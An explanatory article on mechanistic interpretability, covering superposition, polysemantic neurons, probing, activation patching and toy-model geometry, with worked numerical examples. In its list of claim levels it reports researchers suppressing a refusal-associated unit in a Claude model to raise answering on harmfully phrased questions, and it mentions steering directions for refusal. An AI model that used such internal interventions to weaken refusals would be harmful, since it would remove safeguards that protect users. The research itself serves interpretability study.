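# Superposition and Causal Interventions in Mechanistic Interpretability

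## What does it take to explain a network from its insides?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. These parts are the numbers the network produces between input and output, and the learned weights that turn one set of numbers into the next. Two ideas have shaped much of the field's work. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A causal intervention is an experiment in which a researcher changes a number inside a running network and measures the effect on the output.

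Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes neural networks by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Testing a network's behaviour reveals only part of how it works. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might solve such sums by adding and carrying, but the network had learned a method that uses the Fourier transform (a way of writing a signal as a sum of waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect. A perfect score on a test of these sums would not have shown which method the network used.

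### One sentence inside a transformer

When a transformer, the type of language model behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives the prompt "The capital of France is", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and a competent model gives "Paris" the highest score.

The model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, each list has 768 entries. Such a list is a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Each number in it is an activation, and researchers use the same word for the whole vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,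 write the step for layer l as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the stream as it enters the layer, and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention part adds its output. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the components wrote. A researcher can therefore separate the sum into its terms and ask how much each component raised the score of "Paris".

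At the start, the vector at "is" contains nothing about France. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "is" with the key at each position up to that point and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds this output to the stream at "is". If "France" gets most of the weight, the output depends mostly on the vector at "France".

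The other components, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, work on each position separately. Each hidden unit in an MLP block is called a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP blocks often retrieve facts.

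One plausible explanation of the model's response to the prompt is that attention heads bring information about "capital" and "France" to the last position, some neurons respond to the combination, and the vector they write there raises the score of "Paris". To confirm this hypothesis, researchers would have to specify exactly what "information about France" is inside the model, and then show that the answer depends on it.

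### Features, directions and circuits

Such a piece of information is usually called a feature, which loosely means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The field has not yet agreed on a strict definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as an input property that humans can interpret and that the model's activations encode. For example, the token "dog" may have the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which calls the notion "central yet elusive", defines features as the fundamental units of representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler factors, whether or not humans can interpret them. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to matter causally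 to it. Other researchers apply the word to single neurons or to the nodes of a circuit, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The number of features in a layer depends on the definition of a feature. Suppose the stream at "is" also contains a readable trace of the sentence's length, and nothing later in the model depends on that trace. Sentence length is a feature if encoding is enough, but not if a feature must have causal effects. Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying definitions remain elusive, but add that even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

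Most work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector in activation space, and that the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the given input. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the direction for "about France" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "is a question" is (0.8, −0.6). An input with France at strength 2 and question at strength 1 gives the vector (2.0, 1.0). Neither entry alone represents the France feature. Multiplying the vector entry by entry with the France direction and adding the products recovers the feature's strength: 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The question feature doesn't affect this result because the two directions are perpendicular. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some features, and the success of many simple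 methods supports it. The strong form covers all features, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found it false for some models.

A circuit is a proposed mechanism for one behaviour. Formally, it is a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the routes information takes between them. The story about France becomes a circuit hypothesis once we specify which heads and neurons are involved and how they connect.

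### Presence and use

An obvious way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property the researcher has chosen. To probe for "the sentence mentions a European country", a researcher could collect the activations at the last position for thousands of labelled sentences, fit a classifier to most of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of grammatical gender. If gender should help a model work out which noun a pronoun refers to, a probe can check whether the model encodes the gender of nouns.

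A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used control versions of a training task in which a chosen linguistic property could not affect performance. Probes still reliably recovered the property from models trained on these versions. The researchers suspected that some of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that such models often start with.

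Probes can succeed even on networks with random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that, for every pair of input features, one can read off from a suitable random single-layer MLP whether both are active, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. A probe for "mentions a capital and mentions France" might thus succeed on a network that had learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) probed a transformer with random weights on chess transcripts, and the probes scored 0.89 for castling rights. Whether a player may still castle correlates with the number of moves played and with the notation in the transcript, so the probes could do well without any representation of the board.

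*Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not itself use, so many researchers prefer linear probes. Others also run the probe on randomised labels to see how much it can learn by itself. These precautions help to separate what the activations contain from what the probe has worked out, but they don't show whether the network uses that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as well established, and notes that the residual stream contains information beyond what appears in the model's next-token predictions.

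### Choosing a unit and testing it

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing something inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found single neurons in the middle layers of language models that detect French text. They then ablated one such neuron in each of two models, removing its contribution. The loss (the measure of prediction error) rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

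The larger model may make little use of the fact that a text is French, or it may rely on that fact heavily but spread it over many neurons, so that losing one hardly matters. Ablating a single neuron cannot show which is true, because the experiment rests on the assumption that the neuron is the right thing to remove.

To explain a network from its insides, researchers must find the units in which to explain it and test whether an explanation in those units is true. These are the field's two main problems. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. When validation fails, either the description or the decomposition may be at fault. The parts that engineers built in are not always suitable units. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond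 to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers.

An intervention still requires choosing a unit. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, they might copy the whole stream vector at the last position from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the difference between the two prompts lies somewhere in that vector. But the vector has hundreds of entries and may represent many features, which the experiment does not separate. The experiment also does not reveal anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A more exact test needs a smaller unit, perhaps a single direction, which a researcher must first propose.

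Plausible proposals are easy to produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set had a pattern in common. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate of the activation vector in BERT, an older language model from Google. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen direction, or were random collections of sentences. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random collections. A convincing description therefore does little to show that a direction is one of the network's own units. We also need to connect the direction to what the network does, which requires an intervention.

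### Six levels of claim

Papers that report having "found a feature" may have established quite different things. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels by the evidence each needs. They call any procedure that reads feature values out of an activation vector a "decoder".

- L1, representation. Some decoder predicts the feature better than one could without the activations. The neurons that detect French text support a claim of this kind.
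- L2, accessibility. A decoder of a stated type, for example a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error. Linear probes on a transformer with proper training on chess transcripts recovered properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1.
- L3, identification. The researcher has recovered the feature directions themselves. So far this is easiest to check on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained several sparse autoencoders on them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One design recovered 99.9% of the true directions. Two others accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data and yet came close to only 3 of the 3,200.
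- L4, functional substitution. One can replace the activations with a reconstruction and the model behaves as before. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced MLP blocks with more readable substitutes and added error terms for whatever the substitutes missed. On a given prompt the result matches the original model exactly, but it does so by construction. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output, as they weighted it, ran through the error terms.
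- L5, causal deployment. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the route that the researcher proposed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered 129 two-choice questions with full accuracy, and with 48.1% accuracy once the questions expressed harmful intent. Researchers then pushed down a single learned unit associated with refusal, and accuracy returned to 93%. They did not test broadly for side effects.
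- L6, mechanistic faithfulness. The account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it. Evidence here is thin. In a test from May 2026, a language model had to pick out which of three to five similar-looking units would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from examples of what activated each unit, and 0.355 when it also had each unit's links to the output and to later units.

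Shi and colleagues say explicitly that the levels in this list do not form a general chain of implications, so meeting one does not always mean meeting those below it. An intervention can succeed without identifying how the network represents the thing in question. Barez and colleagues say, for example, that a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only one of several structures that represent refusal, or only part of one.

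## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

The neuron is the obvious unit to try first because the network already computes one number for each neuron, so nobody has to search for it. Some early results were also encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. If every neuron were like that, researchers could explain a network by labeling each neuron and then reading the connections between them, which would be slow but straightforward.

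*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one unit might respond to several features back to Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. The earliest clear observation of this in machine learning is in a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some neurons in image networks represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Neuroscientists call the same thing in brains mixed selectivity.

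### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a shape that cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates the neuron strongly. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common element.

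After thousands of hours of inspecting neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron was understandable. But they called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the study of circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which can't be examined individually.

They also found a circuit that seemed to explain where such neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car neuron that responds when the previous layer detects wheels in the lower part of a region and car windows in the upper part. The weights to the next layer spread this car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of passing it to another pure car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it could not have mixed them because it had trouble telling them apart. Olah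 and colleagues proposed that sharing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. They called this superposition, though Cammarata himself argued for a different interpretation of such neurons in 2026.

The circuit is better evidence than neuron 4e:55 alone, because it includes the weights that do the mixing. Still, it is one circuit in one network, and it shows only that a car signal reaches dog neurons. Showing that the layer represents more features than it has neurons would require some way of counting the features.

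### Two audits of language-model neurons

A few striking neurons do not tell us how common the problem is. In 2023 two teams examined language-model neurons more systematically.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. One of the researchers scored neurons alongside latents from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. The researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific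 it was, and how well it fitted both the unit's activations and its effect on the output.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for latents scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude judged from a description which tokens a unit made more likely, and was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for latents, against 50% for guessing. The model was very small, and the annotator was an author, though a blinded one. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a neuron that nobody can describe might have several meanings, one obscure meaning, or none.

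In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI worked on a far larger scale, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) give the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the five that activated it most, together with the activations. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron, then predicted its activations on new text from that description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

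OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes on the work, that neurons in one layer averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718. A high average is unsurprising because the search optimised this score, but the result shows that a layer can contain directions with much better descriptions than its neurons.

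Some of the fault probably lies with GPT-4 rather than the neurons, since OpenAI found that human explanations were better than GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, but these did little for the typical neuron. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the best prompt raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the same prompt raised it from 0.121 to 0.124, a difference well within the noise.

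Even descriptions with high scores can be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*) took 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and tested their descriptions on new sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

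The original scoring could easily miss such errors because it used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random excerpts almost never contain "2001", so the description would probably get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations and found no evidence that the model used these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions.

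Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic also depend on what counts as "unrelated". *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, more than 60% of these highly active neurons were common to favourable and unfavourable film reviews, which the paper takes as a high degree of polysemanticity. But both classes are about films, so a neuron that responded only to actors' names would count as polysemantic. This overlap is much weaker evidence of polysemanticity than a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean.

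### Two features, turned by 45 degrees

Superposition necessarily produces polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along its own direction, at least one neuron must take part in two or more features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports small trained networks in which neurons went from responding to one feature to responding to several as the features became sparser, with both types of neuron sometimes present in the same network. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because rotating a layer that has no superposition can also produce them.

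Take two neurons and two features, "cat face" and "car front". At first each feature has a neuron to itself, so the cat direction is (1, 0) and the car direction is (0, 1). An image with cat at strength 2 and car at strength 1 gives the activations (2, 1). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. The cat direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the car direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The same image now gives

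2 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1 × (−0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0.71, 2.12).

A cat raises both neurons, while a car lowers one and raises the other. Both neurons are polysemantic, because each responds to both cats and cars. The cat and car directions are still perpendicular, since 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so no information is lost. Reading along each direction, as with the France feature earlier, recovers the original strengths of 2 and 1.

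Shi and colleagues use this case to explain their definition of superposition, which requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. The rotated layer fails the first condition but satisfies the second perfectly. Its polysemantic neurons come from the choice of axes, and rotation does not change the angle between two feature directions. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove superposition, and neither do the thousands of poorly described neurons in GPT-2 XL.

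### Why the neuron axes matter in some layers

Given this example, it may be unclear why anyone expected single neurons to mean anything. Two perpendicular directions can be oriented in infinitely many ways, and only a few of those orientations line up with the neurons.

The reason is that the nonlinear function inside an MLP block acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the rotated layer receives an image of only a car, at strength 1. The two sums are (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, leaving (0, 0.71). Reading off the features now gives 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for car, so a later layer would receive a cat signal of 0.5 even though the image contains no cat. With the original axes, the sums would have been (0, 1), and ReLU would have changed nothing. Lining features up with neurons avoids this error, so training can favor that arrangement. Researchers say such a layer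 has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes some axes special.

That pressure has limits. If both neurons had a large constant added, the sums would never fall below zero and the rotated features would pass through ReLU unchanged, but ReLU would then do nothing useful for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* notes that even with a privileged basis, a network can represent features as combinations of neurons.

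Training puts much less pressure on features to align with the axes of the residual stream, because components only read the stream through matrices and add to it. If we rotated every vector in the stream of GPT-2 small and changed all the reading and writing matrices to compensate, then apart from some details of the rescaling step, each attention head and MLP block would receive the same input as before, and the model would give the same answers. Nothing in these operations distinguishes the 17th of the stream's 768 entries from any other direction. The axes may still matter a little, since common training algorithms adjust each weight separately, but a single entry of the stream is less likely to be a meaningful unit than an MLP neuron is.

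### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

Chance can put two features on the same neuron even when the neuron axes are privileged and there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. The weights are random before training, so each feature happens to affect some neuron slightly more than the others, and training tends to strengthen these initial links. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 100 features, and each feature starts out strongest on a random neuron. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share a neuron from the start. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites Lecomte and colleagues' mathematical argument that such collisions can leave polysemantic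 neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

Lecomte and colleagues report that this happens under regularisation (extra terms in training that favour simpler solutions) and under noise inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a related effect of dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. Spreading a feature over several neurons protects it against the loss of any one of them, but each of those neurons then has to represent several features.

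It is unclear how much of this mixing in large models arises by chance. Sharing a neuron does no harm if the two features never occur together, but if they often do, the network makes errors and training favors separating them. The distinction matters in practice because accidental mixing might be removable without hurting performance, while a network without superposition would have to represent fewer features. Lecomte and colleagues call for research to measure this trade-off.

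Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build language models without superposition. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. This is not superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition, because no decoder could recover from the neuron whether A or B was present.

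All of this assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, but some codes do not work that way. Three neurons that are each on or off can label eight objects, just as three binary digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 7. Each neuron is then on for four of the eight objects, which may have nothing in common. This code works only if one object appears at a time, because adding the patterns for two objects can give the label of a third (001 plus 010 is 011). *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a step towards such a code, a small network in which each of ten very sparse features corresponded to a pair of neurons, and suggests that adding more features would eventually lead to a dense binary code.

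Finally, the neuron may have one meaning that the observer has missed. A neuron that activates on league tables, election results and lists of best-selling books looks polysemantic until someone notices that all three are rankings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* notes that splitting words into tokens can also cause confusion. Words with unrelated meanings can share a fragment, so a neuron that responds to the fragment will seem to mix their meanings. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent single concepts that humans do not understand or have no words for. The surest way to rule out a hidden single meaning is to know the true features in advance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when it combines input features that are independent by construction, but nobody has a list of such features for ordinary text.

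To distinguish superposition from a rotation, we have to look at directions rather than neurons. A rotated layer has at most as many features as neurons, and rotating the axes back gives each feature its own coordinate. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so no rotation can give each one its own coordinate. Bricken and colleagues split the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, many of which were far easier to understand than the neurons. But they chose that number themselves and used from 512 to 131,072 latents in other runs, so we can't infer from the number of latents how many features the layer represents.

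## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A layer of that size that represents more than m features must therefore give some of them overlapping directions. Reading along one direction then also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it. This error is called interference, and representing extra features only helps if later layers can still recover them despite it.

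The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use comes from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, which states its two conditions, overlap and recovery, more exactly. Suppose there are d features, with values f₁, f₂ and so on, which we collect in a vector f. Each feature has a direction wᵢ in a layer with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. If we make these directions the columns of a matrix W, the layer's activation vector is

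h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … (one term for each feature).

A set of features is in superposition if it meets both conditions:

- Overlap. The direction of every feature in the set is not perpendicular to the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recovery. A single decoder reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average value. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε, and with ε = 0.1 the decoder must account for at least 90% of the variance. Because the error is averaged over inputs, a decoder can pass this test and still fail badly on rare inputs.

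Two directions in a plane can overlap and still meet both conditions, even though the plane has room for two perpendicular ones. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension, which can exceed 1 only if the layer's directions overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, studied this in about the smallest network that can show it. The network compresses f into h = Wf and then tries to restore f. To do so it multiplies h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped), adds a vector b with one adjustable number per feature, and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

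‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared errors over all features. The entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the overlap between wᵢ and wⱼ, that is, their dot product. With d perpendicular directions of length 1, WᵀW would leave f unchanged and the loss could be zero, but m dimensions don't have room for them. The researchers generated the inputs themselves, so they knew the true features.

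### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently of the other, and is on for 5% of inputs, so p = 0.05. If the features have the opposite directions 1 and −1, then

h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The table compares this decoder with the best linear decoder for the first feature, 0.05 + 0.5h.

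| Features on | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁ and f₂ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p² = 0.0025. The features then cancel and look like an empty input, so both estimates are off by 1 and the expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005. Keeping only the first feature and always estimating the second as 0 gives an expected squared error of p = 0.05, which is ten times as large. Estimating the second feature at its average value instead only reduces this error to 0.0475.

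For each feature, the ReLU decoder's error is 0.0025 and the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. It approaches 1 as the features become sparser, while the linear decoder's R² stays at 0.5. The ReLU decoder can output 0 at both h = −1 and h = 0 and output 1 at h = 1, because it replaces negative values with 0. The linear decoder can't, because its estimate changes by the same amount from h = −1 to h = 0 as from h = 0 to h = 1.

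Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition because some decoder recovers the features to within the tolerance, but no linear decoder does. They call it linear superposition if a linear decoder is enough. A researcher who trained a linear probe on this layer would get an R² of only 0.5 and might conclude that the layer barely represents the feature, even though one ReLU would recover nearly all of it.

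### Three features in a plane

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two of these directions is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, projecting the layer's vector onto the three directions gives (t, −t/2, −t/2). ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (t, 0, 0), which matches the original feature strengths exactly for any t.

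If two features are active at strength t, the readings are (t/2, t/2, −t). The decoder picks out the right two features but halves their strengths. If all three are active at strength t, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

A better decoder could fix the error that occurs when two features are active. Adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged, so (t, t, 0) and (2t, 2t, t) produce the same h. If features can't be negative, a decoder could choose the combination with the smallest total among those that produce the observed h. It would recover (t, t, 0) exactly, along with any other combination in which at least one of the three features is off. How many features a layer can usefully hold therefore depends on their directions, how many are active together, and what reads them.

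### What training finds

Both examples use directions chosen by hand, and training might not produce anything like them. *Toy Models of Superposition* first tested whether it does with 20 features in 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, where importance is the weight the loss gives to errors in that feature.

Without the final ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features, each in a direction perpendicular to the others, no matter how sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the network began to represent extra ones in overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs like the one in the table. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

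In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it represented two. When each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Researchers at DeepMind, Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

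The ReLU can make it worthwhile to represent more than m features because it removes some of the loss caused by overlap. In the linear network, representing a feature lowers the loss, but each overlap with another feature raises it in proportion to the overlap squared, and representing more than m features never gives a net benefit. With the ReLU, some overlaps add no loss when only one feature is active. A negative overlap produces a negative reading for the inactive feature, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative b does the same for a small positive overlap, though it also weakens the active feature's reading. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

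The researchers returned to two features in one dimension and varied sparsity and the second feature's importance, from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much. The network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or placed it opposite the first. The changes between these outcomes looked abrupt, so the researchers called them phase changes, by analogy with water freezing. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross. In the on-off example above, the losses p and 2p² cross at p = 0.5, so the opposite pair is better than the single feature only when p is below 0.5.

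The boundaries are more complicated than this suggests. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, leaving out b, and found that one of the transitions is continuous. He also found another regime at low sparsity, where both features get similar weights of about 0.71 and the network fails to distinguish them. Redwood Research found that the results are quite different with other activation functions.

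With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small regular shapes. To describe these, *Toy Models of Superposition* measures what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. For three directions at 120 degrees, the formula gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The measured values clustered at ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons, and ⅜ for square antiprisms. The researchers remarked that this seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their model. Work by Shi and colleagues seems to support that caution. They report that a related toy model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small shapes.

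*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied much larger toy networks, with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. All the features were equally important and equally common, but narrow networks still gave some of them directions of substantial length and the rest directions of almost zero length. Even these narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. As the width grew, more features got substantial directions, until all of them had one. The width at which this happens grows roughly as E log(d/E), where d is the total number of features and E is the average number active. Here that expression is about 265, though the actual width also includes a constant factor. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to be represented.

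### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments use independent features, but the features of real text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room they got neighbouring directions, and with even less the network merged them into one. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions, which makes sense because their interference does no harm.

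Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When dimensions were scarce, or when training penalised large weights, the networks placed words on related topics close together and arranged the months in a circle. Some interference is then useful, because "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which often does appear in the same passage. If the features are so strongly correlated that their values vary in only m independent ways, even a linear decoder can recover all d of them.

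This helps only when the usual correlations hold. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a layer that relies on December to signal Christmas would read less accurately. A network that can reason about unusual combinations needs to limit such interference.

### How much can a layer hold?

Some overlap is unavoidable, and there is an exact lower limit on it. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, take the overlap of each direction with every other, square these numbers and add them up. The total is at least

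d(d − m)/m.

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches it. The squared overlap is about 0.095 for directions 72 degrees apart and about 0.655 for those 144 degrees apart. The total counts each pair twice, once from each feature, so it has ten terms of each kind, and 10 × 0.095 + 10 × 0.655 = 7.5.

The limit comes from the matrix WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to d. At most m of them can be nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least d²/m, a minimum reached when those m are equal. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal entries contribute d, which leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries.

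In a wide layer, this total is spread so thinly that each pair of directions hardly overlaps. If the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small represented 100,000 features, the lowest possible average squared overlap would be about 0.0013, which corresponds to directions roughly 2 degrees from perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a layer is unlikely to run out of them. The number of features that can be active at once is a tighter constraint, because their interference adds up.

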